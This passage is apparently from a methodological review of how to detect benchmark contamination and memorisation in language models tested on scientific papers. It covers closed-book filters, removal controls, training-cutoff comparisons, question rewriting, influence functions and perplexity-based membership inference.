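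The score of zero is good evidence that the model could not recite the results, but it is not conclusive. The band of ±0.2 is wide, and many effects in the social sciences are smaller than one standard deviation, so a model making reasonable guesses should have landed within the band at least occasionally. The model may have often declined to give a number. A model can also know that an effect was positive and large without knowing its exact size, which would help it on many benchmark questions.

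*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents that run experiments in simulated versions of real laboratories. Its tasks are built from public records, so a model might already know how a case ended. Without tools or data, Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the source's conclusion for none of the tasks, although it worked out the right answer for two from general knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled it for one. The researchers separated recalling the source from deriving the answer, whereas a plain closed-book score would count both as correct answers. As a second check, they changed the facts of the simulated laboratory.

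These low figures fit the earlier evidence that models mostly retain information that appears in many documents. But they are lower bounds on what the models have stored, because models often fail to recall facts stored in their weights.

### Removing a study piece by piece

An experimenter can also remove the material in steps and see where the score drops sharply. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, using published studies that had introduced a deep learning model for a scientific prediction problem. They asked Claude Opus 5 to write a program that makes the same predictions, and ran it without web access. They scored the program by the share it recovers of the published model's advantage over a trivial predictor, such as one that always predicts the average, so 0 matches the trivial predictor and 1 matches the published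 model. This score has the same form as the normalised score, with the trivial predictor in place of the closed-book run.

| What Claude Opus 5 received | Median score over nine tasks |
|---|---|
| The paper's text and all the data | 0.88 |
| The data without the paper's text (two versions) | 0.83 and 0.82 |
| Half of the training rows | 0.80 |
| A tenth of the training rows | 0.62 |
| No training data | 0.17 |
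| No test inputs either (two versions) | 0.00 |

Only the condition without training data and the two without test inputs differ significantly from the first. With nine tasks, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the paper's text, so the fall from 0.88 to 0.83 might be real.

If the score drops only slightly when the text is removed, the data may be enough for a competent programmer, or the model may remember the paper. Ellington and colleagues acknowledge that Claude Opus 5 may have seen the papers or datasets in training. The score of 0.17 without training data limits how much memory and general knowledge could achieve by themselves, but not how much memory could add when the data is available, because a model needs data to apply a remembered method. The experiment gives better evidence about what the task requires, which is mostly the training data, than about where the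 model's knowledge came from.

### Dropping the questions that models can already answer

Some benchmark builders run one or more models closed-book on every question and delete the questions the models get right. In the example, this removes 90 questions and leaves 110. With the paper, the model gets 80 of those 110 right, or 73 per cent, compared with 80 per cent on the full set.

The 90 deleted questions include about 37 that the model answered correctly by guessing. If lucky guesses are unrelated to difficulty, deleting these questions only makes the test smaller. But questions that are easy to guess are often also easy to answer from the text, in which case the remaining 110 are harder on average than the full set of questions the model could not answer from memory.

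Moharir and colleagues try to limit the role of luck by using three models: GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They drop a question if at least two of the three answer it correctly without the case file. On a four-option question, a single model that guesses will be right 25 per cent of the time, while at least two of three models guessing independently will be right 16 per cent of the time. However, the rule keeps some questions that a model can answer from memory. If one model knows the answer and the other two guess, both guesses will be wrong with a probability of 9 in 16, and the question will stay in the test.

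The filter removed 190 of RECON's 1,604 questions, or 11.8 per cent. A program had invented the events in the case files, so the models could not have memorised them. They must have answered the removed questions by guessing, by reasoning from what usually happens in such cases, or by using clues in the questions. A filter of this kind therefore removes guessable questions as well as memorised ones, so the number it removes is not an estimate of contamination.

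Filtering has two other side effects that matter when reading the final scores. First, the closed-book score on the filtered set is low because the builders chose the questions that way. The three models averaged about 5.7 per cent on the remaining RECON questions, which Moharir and colleagues describe as a floor biased downward by construction. Subtracting it from an open-book score would exaggerate the context gain. Second, filtering raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. A model that knows the true answer will not match a wrong key, so the question survives. If ten of the 200 keys in the example were wrong, about eight of those questions would remain, and their share would rise from 5 to 7 per cent.

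A closed-book filter removes only the questions that the models used for filtering could answer. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested three sizes of nanochat, a family of small open models, on general questions unrelated to papers. Closed-book accuracy rose with model size. On one question set, adding a passage containing the answer multiplied the smallest model's accuracy by 2.4 and the largest model's by 1.9. A set filtered with the smallest model would still contain many questions that the largest could answer from memory.

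This protection also weakens over time. Gu and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B can now answer some of MuSiQue's questions without the reference passages, although the questions have not changed since 2021. The questions themselves may have been in its training data, since the dataset has been public for years. Models will probably also become able to answer more questions from a benchmark built from papers without seeing those papers, as later reviews, textbooks and discussions repeat the findings.

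Running the filter again for each new model makes their scores incomparable, because each model is tested on a different set of questions. Suppose a newer model answers 170 of the 200 example questions with the paper, 130 without it, and 125 both ways. Filtering out the 130 leaves 70 questions, and the model gets 45 of them right with the paper. Its score is 64 per cent, below the older model's 73, although it did better in both runs, because the filter left it with fewer and harder questions. A safer practice is to keep all the questions and publish both scores for every model, so that readers can see when a closed-book score has risen.

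### Whether the content of the text made the difference

Supplying the paper gives the model facts, but it can also signal what kind of answer the experimenter wants, for instance a short technical phrase instead of a paragraph. Removing the paper takes away both kinds of help, so a context gain doesn't prove that the model used what the paper reports, though it is usually taken as proof.

Oh and colleagues measured the two separately on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers in which annotators marked the passages that support each answer. An encoder compresses these passages into a single vector, and a small trained module converts the vector into input for the language model, which does not receive the text itself. The researchers trained one copy of the module on the vectors of the actual passages and another on an average vector that is the same for every question and carries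 no facts about the specific paper. Then they replaced the output of each module with zeros. The scores are F1 on 979 questions.

| What the module was trained on | Module working | Output set to zero | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supporting passages | 19.98 | 6.82 | 13.16 |
| The same constant for every question | 12.54 | 6.82 | 5.73 |

Zeroing the module trained on the constant input lowered the score by 5.73 points, even though that module had never supplied any facts about a paper. A drop after removal therefore does not prove that the model used the content. The content did matter in this experiment, because the module trained on real passages scored 7.43 points more than the one trained on the constant. But someone who had only zeroed the module trained on real passages would have credited the content with all 13.16 points.

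The constant input also shows a weakness of the normalised score, which can be well above zero even when the model receives nothing from the paper. On the same questions, the constant input produced 25.9 per cent of the gain from the full text, compared with 58.2 per cent for the real passages. This control seems to be rare. Oh and colleagues found no clear example of it in 19 papers on learned compression of text.

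When the researchers trained the language model on the supporting passages as ordinary text, it reached an F1 of 62.5. These systems are weak by current standards, and one vector holds far less than a page of text, so the size of the effect will not carry over to a leading model that reads whole papers.

Most benchmark builders cannot train a module inside a commercial model, but they can run a swap control, which gives the model the text from a different question. If the model does as well with the wrong text as with the right one, any gain from adding text did not come from its content. Oh and colleagues ran this control with a released compression model on the 11,313 trivia questions. "Match" is the share of outputs that contain an accepted answer.

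| Input | F1 | Match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 19.38 | 57.01 |
| A passage from another question | 24.78 | 56.45 |
| The passage found for the question | 29.88 | 65.73 |

The wrong passage raised F1 by half as much as the right one but did not raise the match score at all. Most likely it brought the wording of the answers closer to the accepted ones without making the model right more often. On one of two further sets of general questions, however, the wrong passage raised the match score by about 4 points. Experimenters who swap passages should therefore report a measure that ignores length and wording alongside any measure of overlap.

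Xia and colleagues gave a model images of 16 pages from a document, with and without text that software had extracted from those pages. Adding the text raised strict accuracy by 13 to 16 points. Adding text extracted from an unrelated document instead changed accuracy by +1.9 points on one type of question and −1.7 on the other, neither distinguishable from zero. A second model graded the answers as correct or not, so wording mattered less than it does for F1.

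The choice of replacement text also affects the result. A passage from an unrelated document differs in topic as well as in facts, so a model might do better with the right text just because it sets the subject. To rule this out on QASPER, Oh and colleagues took a replacement of matching length from the same paper, excluding the marked passages. F1 fell from 19.98 to 4.74, so the advantage of the right passage clearly did not come from its topic. But the model scored 6.82 with the input set to zero, which means the wrong passage was worse than none and the 15-point fall overstates what the right passage contributed.

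Replacement text from the same document can also contain the answer. Xia and colleagues replaced the pages containing the evidence with other pages from the document. The answer still appeared in the extracted text for 4.8 per cent of the questions that needed two pages of evidence and 12.4 per cent of those that needed one, because documents repeat important values in abstracts, headers and cross-references. After they excluded these cases, the document's own text still raised accuracy by 2.8 points. In the velmurin paper, deleting the results section would not remove the answer if the abstract also gave the half-life as 12 days.

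## Comparing papers from before and after the training cutoff

Withholding a paper from the prompt does not remove what the model learned about it in training. To get questions that a model cannot have memorised, experimenters can use papers published after its training cutoff. In the standard design, they date each question by its source paper and compare the model's accuracy on questions from before and after the cutoff. If a model gets 60 per cent right on the older papers and 52 per cent on the newer ones, testers usually attribute the 8-point drop to memory.

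The training cutoff depends on the model, so the velmurin paper falls after the cutoff for Claude Fable 5 but before it for Claude Fable 5.1.

### What the comparison assumes

This comparison only works if the stated cutoff is accurate. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested stated cutoffs with 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. It scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to find abrupt drops in scores by event date. GPT-OSS-120B's scores dropped at September 2023, although OpenAI gives July 2024 as its cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped from 1.25 to 0.93 at February 2023, then to 0.05 at December 2024, close to its stated cutoff of January 2025. Some of these drops may reflect refusals, because developers train some models to decline questions about events after a certain date.

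Cutoffs also differ between kinds of text. *Dated Data* (2024) measured how well models predicted successive versions of the same resource and took the date of the best-predicted version as the effective cutoff. These dates often differed sharply from the reported cutoffs, partly because new web crawls contain a lot of old text. A model's cutoff for news may therefore be a poor guide to which arXiv papers it has seen.

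Using the wrong cutoff date makes the measured drop in scores from older to newer papers too small. Suppose having a paper in the training data adds 9 points to a model's score. If a third of the "before" papers and all of the "after" papers were missing from the training data, the measured drop would be only 6 points. In general, if a share *u* of the older papers is missing from the training data and a share *s* of the newer papers is in it, the measured drop is (1 − *u* − *s*) times the true effect.

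The comparison also assumes that questions from newer papers are as hard as questions from older ones. If the newer questions are harder, a model will score lower on them even if it remembers none of the papers, while easier questions can hide a real effect of memory.

Finally, the older literature must not contain the newer results or make them easy to guess. A journal article may have had a preprint a year earlier, and a theorem may confirm a conjecture that specialists already believed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that turns new mathematics papers into test questions. In its original pipeline, a model read each paper and discarded the question if earlier work cited in the paper would let someone infer the answer. Such a filter cannot catch everything, since a model that knows the half-lives of several herbicides similar to velmurin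 might well guess that velmurin's is 12 days.

### RealMath and the missing fall

*RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 9,000 mathematics papers from arXiv. A model picked out theorems with a single exact answer, such as a formula for the number of objects of a certain kind, turned each into a question, and dropped the trivial ones. After human review, 633 questions remained. Each tested model received the question and the part of the paper before the theorem. The best model, o3, answered 49.1 per cent correctly.

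The papers came from two periods, May to September 2022 and December 2024 to March 2025. Three models with cutoffs between these periods (GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) did better on the newer papers, which could not have been in their training data. The researchers doubted that mathematics had become easier. They suggested that the models had trained on a lot of mathematics from shortly before their cutoffs and so had learned more about current research topics. If so, the models' scores on the newer papers partly reflect what they had learned about the same subjects from older literature.

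### Test of Time

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They collected 20,277 physics and mathematics papers posted on arXiv from May 2023 to June 2025. Using the RealMath method, they had o4-mini write questions that need more than five steps of reasoning. Automatic filtering and a manual check, which rejected 47 questions, left 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers. They tested eight models, two from each of four families. The table shows how much each model's accuracy changed after its cutoff, in percentage points.

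| Model | Cutoff used | Physics | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | +4.9 | −3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | +0.4 | −5.2 |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | +3.7 | +1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | +4.4 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | +5.1 | +1.5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | August 2024 | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | +5.9 | +3.1 |

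Accuracy rose by 2.19 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78). The rise came mostly from physics, where the average was 3.6 points. In mathematics the average rise was 0.8 points, which could be noise.

The interval is probably too narrow because it treats the 16 results as independent, but all eight models answered the same questions. If the physics questions from late 2024 happened to be easy, they would have raised every model's score. The table is good evidence that accuracy did not fall in general, and weaker evidence that it rose.

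The cutoffs in the table are also uncertain. The date for DeepSeek-R1-0528 matches the drop that Pęzik and colleagues found on news questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they found the last drop in June 2024, seven months before the date used here. If its knowledge of papers also ended then, about a third of the months on its "before" side belong on the "after" side, and a real fall would look about a third smaller, though it could not appear as a rise.

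### The same papers as blanks

Zhang, Dev and colleagues suspected that o4-mini had changed the material so much that the tested models could no longer connect the questions with papers they had seen. To test this, they made cloze questions from the abstracts, with five blanks in each. A model judge decided whether each answer matched the missing phrase.

Scores were lower on papers from after the cutoff. On the abstracts of the RealMath papers, GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost between 3.5 and 5.3 points. On 400 papers from the researchers' own collection, o4-mini lost only 0.7 points, Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.3 and Llama-4-Scout 1.5.

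The second set of results is weak. With about 2,000 blanks split between the two sides of the cutoff, chance produces differences of around 2 points. Llama-4-Scout even gained half a point on BLEU, which measures matching word sequences. The drops on the RealMath abstracts are more convincing, but those two groups of papers are more than two years apart, so any change in how mathematicians write abstracts would also affect the gap.

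Memory of the paper accounts for little of the cloze score. o4-mini correctly filled in 49.7 per cent of the blanks in papers from before its cutoff and 49.0 per cent in papers from after it. One published sample suggests how a model can fill in a blank without remembering the paper. The abstract defines "the ___ Schur process", and a later sentence mentions "the symplectic Schur process", which reveals the missing word.

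### Rewriting questions that had shown a fall

The researchers then had o4-mini rewrite questions from sets where accuracy had dropped after the training cutoff. The first set was LiveCodeBench, which had 400 programming problems from May 2023 to March 2024. The rewritten problems had new wording and matching test cases, but the same algorithm solved them. For example, a task to find two numbers in an array that add up to a target became a task to find two weights in a list with a given total. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on the original problems from after their cutoffs, but the drop was no longer clear on the rewritten ones.

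They also wrote multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's archive of current events, again not from papers, and rewrote the questions while keeping the options.

| Change after cutoff, in points | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | −2.65 | −1.04 | −7.59 |
| Rewritten questions | −0.62 | +2.81 | −4.99 |

Rewriting weakened the fall but did not always remove it, since GPT-4o mini still lost 5 points. The result for GPT-4 is harder to explain by memory alone, because blocking recall can remove an advantage on the older questions but cannot create one on the newer questions unless those were easier to begin with. o4-mini may have made some questions easier or clearer as it rewrote them. Comparing scores before and after rewriting, separately for older and newer questions, would help test this. If rewriting only blocks recall, scores should drop on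 the older questions and stay the same on the newer ones.

### Tracing answers back to a training document

Zhang, Dev and colleagues used OLMo2-7B-Instruct because its training data is public, and chose 40 arXiv papers from that data to be sure the model had seen them. For each paper, they wrote one cloze question and had a model write one multi-step question.

They then estimated which training documents had the most effect on each answer, using influence functions. The influence of a document *z* is approximately

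influence(*z*) ≈ −∇*f*ᵀ (*G* + *λI*)⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *f* is the log-probability of the answer given the question, and *L*(*z*) is the model's training loss on the document. Both gradients are with respect to the weights. The matrix *G* approximates the curvature of the loss, and the constant *λ* keeps the calculation stable. A document gets a high score if training on it a little more would make the answer more likely.

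The researchers ranked a sample of 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, for each question.

| Rank of the source paper | Cloze questions | Model-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.5% (31 of 40) | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
| In the first three | 100% (40 of 40) | 25% (10 of 40) |

The difference is large for such a small sample, and it fits the idea that rewriting weakens the link to the source. However, a cloze question consists almost entirely of sentences from the abstract, so shared wording alone could give the paper a high influence score, even if the model worked out the missing word from the rest of the text. The method looks for signs of recall inside a model, but it does not show that the model would have answered wrongly without the paper.

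The source paper ranked first for only 7 of the 40 model-written questions. But a random ranking would put it first about once in 10,000 questions, so some of these questions are still closely tied to their source papers.

### Two readings of a flat curve

When accuracy does not fall after the cutoff, one explanation is that rewriting the questions has prevented recall. The model may have seen the older papers, but the questions no longer resemble the text it learned, so it has to solve them as it would solve questions from newer papers. If so, the older questions are as good a test of reasoning as the newer ones.

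The other explanation is that memory still helps on the older papers but something else hides the effect. Suppose memory adds 3 points on the older papers and the newer questions are 5 points easier. The model would then score 2 points higher on papers from after its cutoff, close to the average difference in *Test of Time*. *Test of Time* suggests that the growing number of papers on arXiv may include more trivial ones, which would make the questions easier.

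Zhang, Dev and colleagues do not claim that a flat curve rules out contamination. They recommend checking any split by date against other methods, such as asking a model to produce a paper's result from memory.

DeepSeek-R1 (training cutoff October 2023) and DeepSeek-R1-0528 (July 2024) would allow a stronger comparison, because only the second could have been trained on papers from the months in between. If its lead over the first model is larger on those papers than on papers from after both cutoffs, memory is a likely reason. Both models answer the same questions, so a change in difficulty between the two sets of papers would affect them both.

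### ScholarCatalyst

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ScholarCatalyst*, controlled for difficulty in a similar way, using a system with no memory of the papers' contents. They asked 184 researchers, who were lead authors on 207 recent computer science papers, which earlier papers had advanced their projects or could have. The system under test receives a project's initial research question and searches 191,000 papers for the ones the researchers credited. The score is the share of credited papers among its first 20 results.

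The cutoff test used 23 source papers from February to December 2025 and 23 from May to August 2026, matched by subject. Only the first group could have been in the training data of GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a February 2026 cutoff. Each model ran as a search agent, writing its own queries over several rounds. The test compared these agents with a plain retriever, which ranks papers by how similar their text is to the question.

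They also tested whether the models remembered the source papers' bibliographies, since a model that did could name the credited papers without searching. Each model received the question and the source paper's title and abstract, then named up to 30 earlier papers without using search tools. All scores are percentages.

| System | Cutoff | Search, 2025 papers | Search, 2026 papers | From memory, 2025 papers | From memory, 2026 papers |
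|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retriever | – | 35 | 41 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | June 2024 | 32 | 39 | 14 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 36 | 37 | 29 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | 42 | 47 | 40 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | March 2026 | 37 | 41 | 34 | 29 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 42 | 47 | 55 | 54 |

The retriever did worse on the 2025 papers, so their questions were harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 42 to 47 does not by itself rule out an effect of memory, because the harder questions could have hidden it. The model beat the retriever by 7 points on the papers it could have seen and by 6 points on the others, so there is still no sign that it benefited from having seen them. Claude Fable 5.1 cannot be tested this way because its cutoff falls within the second group.

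In the test without search, Gemini 3.7 Flash did 5 points worse on the 2026 papers, which it could not have seen. The drop may not be due to memory, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose cutoff precedes both groups of papers, also did 3 points worse on the 2026 papers. GPT-5.6 Sol did 8 points better on the papers it could not have seen. Models with broad knowledge of a field can name the obvious earlier work on a topic without remembering any one bibliography. Kim and colleagues conclude that memorisation and general ability would explain equally well why more capable models score higher.

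The test would have detected large-scale recall, since Gemini 3.7 Flash's search score on the 2025 papers rose from 37 to 68 when the researchers gave it the actual bibliographies. It could easily have missed a smaller effect. Each group has 23 questions with about three credited papers each, so finding two more papers raises a score by nearly 3 points.

### Benchmarks that keep adding new papers

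A benchmark with a steady supply of new papers can always include some questions that the latest model has not seen. Its builders can also publish the questions, because they will soon replace them. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record scores, LiveBench draws on new arXiv papers, mathematics competitions and news, and replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, or the full set in about six months. MathArena releases a new edition of its main question set, ArXivMath, every month and retires each edition after three months.

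Writing the questions for an ArXivMath edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human review. Running the models costs more. MathArena estimates $11.49 per problem for Gemini 4 Argon, so one pass over the 57 questions of the August 2026 edition would cost about $650. The team skipped the July edition for lack of money. *EternalMath* (2026), another benchmark built from new mathematics papers, uses automation to keep costs down. Its pipeline turns about 95 per cent of the numerical results it selects into checkable problems, and the paper suggests it could produce a million items.

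Automated question writing lets errors through unless someone checks the questions. *RealMath* gives the example of a theorem that the number of "shallow, 123-avoiding centrosymmetric permutations" of even length *n* is *n*²/4 + 1. The question written from it leaves out "shallow". For *n* = 4 the formula gives 5, but 6 permutations fit the question as worded, so a model that answers the question as worded will be marked wrong. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) describes a similar failure in a benchmark that adds new Cochrane reviews every month. One review had two objectives, to assess stem cell injections for arthritic knees and to keep its evidence up to date. The pipeline merged them into one question, which experts judged unanswerable.

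Editions also differ in difficulty. In August 2026 MathArena switched to harder questions, many of them from papers that had settled an open problem, so scores from before and after that change are not comparable. Even when the method stayed the same, all five models in its published comparison did worse on the October edition of ArXivMath than on the September one. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 1.1 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 18.5. With about 50 questions per edition, a few hard ones can cause a drop of several points. Someone who tested only Kimi K3.1 Pro and believed its cutoff lay between the two months could have mistaken the whole drop for the loss of memorised answers.

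Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's scores are almost always very consistent between editions from before and after its release, and take this as support for their protection against contamination. But training ends before release. Claude Fable 5.1 has a cutoff in June 2026, and Anthropic published its system card in September, so papers from July and August predate the release but could not have been in its training data. Given this schedule, one would expect steady scores across the release date, so they are weak evidence of whether older editions leaked into the training data.

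Using recent papers guards against a model answering from memory only if the papers were published after that model's training cutoff. Chen and colleagues count the use of 2024 papers in RPC-Bench as a safeguard, but the models they tested came out in 2025 and may have been trained on those papers.

Benchmark questions can become outdated within months, as new models are released with later training cutoffs. The papers in ScholarCatalyst date from 2025 and 2026, the newest from August 2026. Its builders tested Claude Fable 5.1, whose cutoff is later than all but 6 of the 207 papers. According to *LiveNewsBench* (2026), which uses news rather than papers, fixed benchmarks for web search become outdated in the same way. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a set of questions for models that search the web, plans an update only once a year, because new knowledge is scarce and questions are expensive to make.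 Before each update, its builders will remove the old questions that most of the leading models can answer closed-book.

Questions from papers that newer models may have trained on can still test older models. The August 2026 papers will always be new to GPT-4.1, whose training data ends in June 2024. A fair comparison of two models requires papers published after both models' cutoffs, which may leave only a month or two of papers for the newest models.

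## Hiding a paper's result and checking whether the model remembers it

A benchmark can withhold a paper's result and test whether the model can predict it. For example, the model might see only the methods section of the velmurin paper and have to predict the half-life. It may use its general knowledge of herbicides and soils, which is part of the skill being tested. But if it remembers the result from the paper itself, it can answer without predicting anything. Benchmark builders therefore need to check for memory of the paper, and splitting papers by training cutoff is only one way to do so.

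### Solutions to research problems

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve the problems in 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, without documents or search tools. First, a model reads a paper's abstract and is told to write the research question in two or three sentences without hinting at the method. It then criticises its own draft and scores, among other things, how much of the solution has leaked, from 1 (nothing) to 10 (the draft describes the solution). A second model reviews the draft and can send it back. Average leakage scores were between 1.6 and 2.2. The model solving the problem sees only the final question and proposes a method in three to five sentences, which goes through the same two rounds of criticism.

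A judge model scores rediscovery from 0 to 5 by comparing the proposal with the original abstract. Only a 5 counts as rediscovery, which means the proposal directly states the paper's core idea or main method. A separate score records whether the proposal solves the problem by any method. The ranges cover different choices of reviewer and question writer.

| Model writing the proposals | Rediscovery (%) | Success (%) |
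|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14–19 | 70–79 |
| Qwen-235B | 6–9 | 39–51 |
| Mistral-24B | 4–9 | 31–44 |

Mishra and colleagues take GPT-OSS-120B's high success rate and low rediscovery rate as a sign of problem-solving rather than recall. The low rediscovery rate limits how often the model could have reproduced a paper's own solution. But the prompt asks for a novel, non-obvious method, which discourages a model from offering one it recognises. The model may also be recalling a different solution from other papers. For example, on a problem about making graph neural networks report their uncertainty accurately, the published solution borrowed from neuroscience, while two models proposed established probabilistic techniques.

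It is also hard to judge whether a proposal would work from a paragraph that nobody has implemented. In a blind study, 20 researchers compared the models' proposals with the published ones on how well they solved the problem, and preferred the models' proposals in 73.5 per cent of decided comparisons. In a smaller tournament that the team judged itself, the published abstracts won 17 of 18.

A model that proposes a paper's hidden result does not necessarily remember the paper, either. One question was how to build an associative memory for hierarchical data, given that Euclidean representations distort deep tree-like structures. The published paper uses hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which trees fit well, and two models proposed the same solution. Someone who knows hyperbolic geometry and is told that Euclidean space is the problem would hardly need to have seen the paper to suggest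 this.

Mishra and colleagues concede that some of the 2025 papers may have been public before the models' cutoffs. They used problems from ICLR 2026 for the blind study but did not score rediscovery on them. A lower rediscovery rate on the 2026 papers would have suggested that memory helped with the 2025 ones.

In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) give models the titles and abstracts of the works a paper cites, under anonymous labels, and ask for five hypotheses. A judge then checks each hypothesis against the hidden paper. Across seven models, 3.4 to 15.0 per cent of hypotheses matched the true idea, depending on the model and field. The researchers point out that anonymous labels and a date filter stop leaks through the prompt, but don't prevent recall of what a model has stored in its weights.

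A team of four models, which reviewed each other's proposals and voted on them, had a match rate of 36.0 per cent on all 643 papers and 31.1 per cent on the 236 that appeared after every model's cutoff. The researchers stress that the team scored 2.4 times as much as the best single model on both sets. That ratio would stay constant if memory raised the team's and the single model's scores by the same proportion, so it is no evidence against memory. The 5-point drop on the later papers could be a small effect of memory or a difference between the two sets of papers.

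### Theorems

*Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (LaHue, Burr and colleagues, 2026) hid 61 main theorems from 12 mathematics papers. For each theorem, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrote the preceding setup without the theorem, its conclusion or the proof strategy. It sorted the remaining material into six parts, such as the mathematical objects, the conditions on them, and possible directions for generalising. The same model then wrote 13 conjectures per theorem: one from all six parts, six with one part left out, and six from a single part. Gemma-4-31B scored the resulting 793 conjectures against the true theorems from 0 to 1.

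The average score with all six parts was 0.607. Dropping any one part made little difference. The largest loss, 0.087 from dropping the conditions, was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With only one part, scores fell to between 0.266 and 0.457.

The model that removes the theorem has just read it, so it can leave hints behind. An audit flagged 58 of the 61 setups for possible indirect hints, and the researchers kept all of them after edits. In 12 setups, the suggested directions for generalising came close to stating the theorem. But those hints do not seem to explain the average score, because the suggested directions scored lowest of any part when given alone, and removing them from the full setup did not lower the score.

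Four of the papers appeared after May 2025, the model's presumed cutoff.

| Similarity to the true theorem | Eight earlier papers | Four later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the full setup | 0.619 | 0.630 |
| Average change with one part missing | about 0 | −0.083 |
| Average change with only one part left | −0.218 | −0.346 |

The almost equal scores with the full setup are weak evidence about memory, because a complete setup may be enough to infer the theorem. A later paper by Grimpen, Orth and Stefanou proves that a certain structure has a unique reduced "relative" Gröbner basis, a standard set of generators used in computer algebra. The model conjectured this result. Textbooks explain that ordinary reduced Gröbner bases are unique, and the analogy suggests the new theorem directly.

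The other two rows are a more interesting test, because a model that remembers a paper can fill in a missing definition. Its performance should therefore drop less when context is removed. Performance did drop less on the earlier papers, but neither difference is significant (p = 0.21 and 0.09), and the two groups cover different mixes of subjects. The cutoff date is also uncertain, because DeepSeek has not published one and the researchers relied on a third party's documentation.

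### Real and altered abstracts

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, which tests prediction as a choice between two versions of an abstract. Neuroscientists changed the results in abstracts from the 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* but left the background and methods alone. For example, they changed "decreases" to "increases" wherever consistency required it. Across 200 pairs, the models picked the original 81.4 per cent of the time on average, compared with 63.4 per cent for 171 human experts.

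The models do not answer in words. The researchers compute each version's perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, and count the less surprising version as the model's choice. For a text of *t* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*t*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is lower when a model gives a text's tokens higher probabilities. For example, it is 4 if every token gets a probability of one quarter. Training on an abstract lowers its perplexity, so if a test chooses the abstract with the lower perplexity, it would favor one the model remembers, even if the model couldn't predict the result.

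Luo and colleagues also removed the background and methods, leaving only single sentences that contained the altered results, and accuracy fell sharply. It fell less when they kept the abstract at full length but swapped in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield. The models therefore used details of the study as well as its general topic. They could still have relied on memory, because the opening of a memorised abstract is also a good cue for its ending.

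In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on reversed text also did very well on BrainBench, so a high score need not mean that a model reasons about experiments as a neuroscientist would.

### Perplexity and membership inference

Low perplexity alone is poor evidence of memory, since simple or repetitive text is easy to predict. Luo and colleagues therefore divided a measure of how hard a text is to compress by its perplexity:

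ratio = zlib entropy / perplexity

Zlib is a compression program that has learned nothing from training data. Suppose it compresses two passages to 600 bytes each, and a model has a perplexity of 12 on the first and 3 on the second. Dividing compressed size by perplexity gives 50 and 200. The model predicts the second passage much better than its compressed size suggests, so the model may have memorised it.

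This is a form of membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. A tester computes the ratio for texts known to be in the data and texts known to be outside it, then looks for a threshold that separates the two groups. If there is none, the ratio cannot be used to determine whether a new text was in the data.

Luo and colleagues ran this comparison. With Galactica, for example, they compared arXiv and bioRxiv papers from 2021, which were in its training data, with papers from 2023, which were not. The ratios of the two groups overlapped heavily. By contrast, the Gettysburg Address, which appears many times in most training sets, showed signs of memorisation. The researchers concluded that the models had not memorised BrainBench, and suggested that the models store papers as general patterns.

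The overlap undermines this conclusion. The ratio detects a famous speech but not papers that a model has certainly trained on, so it would look the same whether or not the BrainBench abstracts had been in the data. Models may keep only general patterns from such papers, but they could also retain a paper's finding without its exact wording, and the ratio would probably not show it.

Two other checks are more convincing. The stated cutoffs of Llama 2, Galactica and Falcon all fall in 2022, before the journal published any of the abstracts. Preprints could still have leaked some results, but then articles from early 2023 should have been easier than later ones. The correlation between publication date and difficulty was close to zero for all three models.

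Luo and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, leaving out preprints and the test items. The largest, with 774 million parameters, scored 72 per cent, so a model can beat the human average without having seen the abstracts. This result doesn't explain why the larger models averaged 9 points higher, a gap the researchers attribute to model size and better training data. Higher scores from newer models, such as the 82.5 per cent of Phi-3, released in April 2024, are harder to interpret because the 2023 abstracts may have been in their training data.

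### Asking the model to recite

Commercial developers often withhold the token probabilities needed to compute perplexity, but testers can still ask a model to recite a paper. They give it a cue, such as the title, ask for the abstract or reference list, and measure the overlap with the original. The overlap means little without a baseline from papers the model cannot have seen, because a model that knows the field will get some of the words right anyway.

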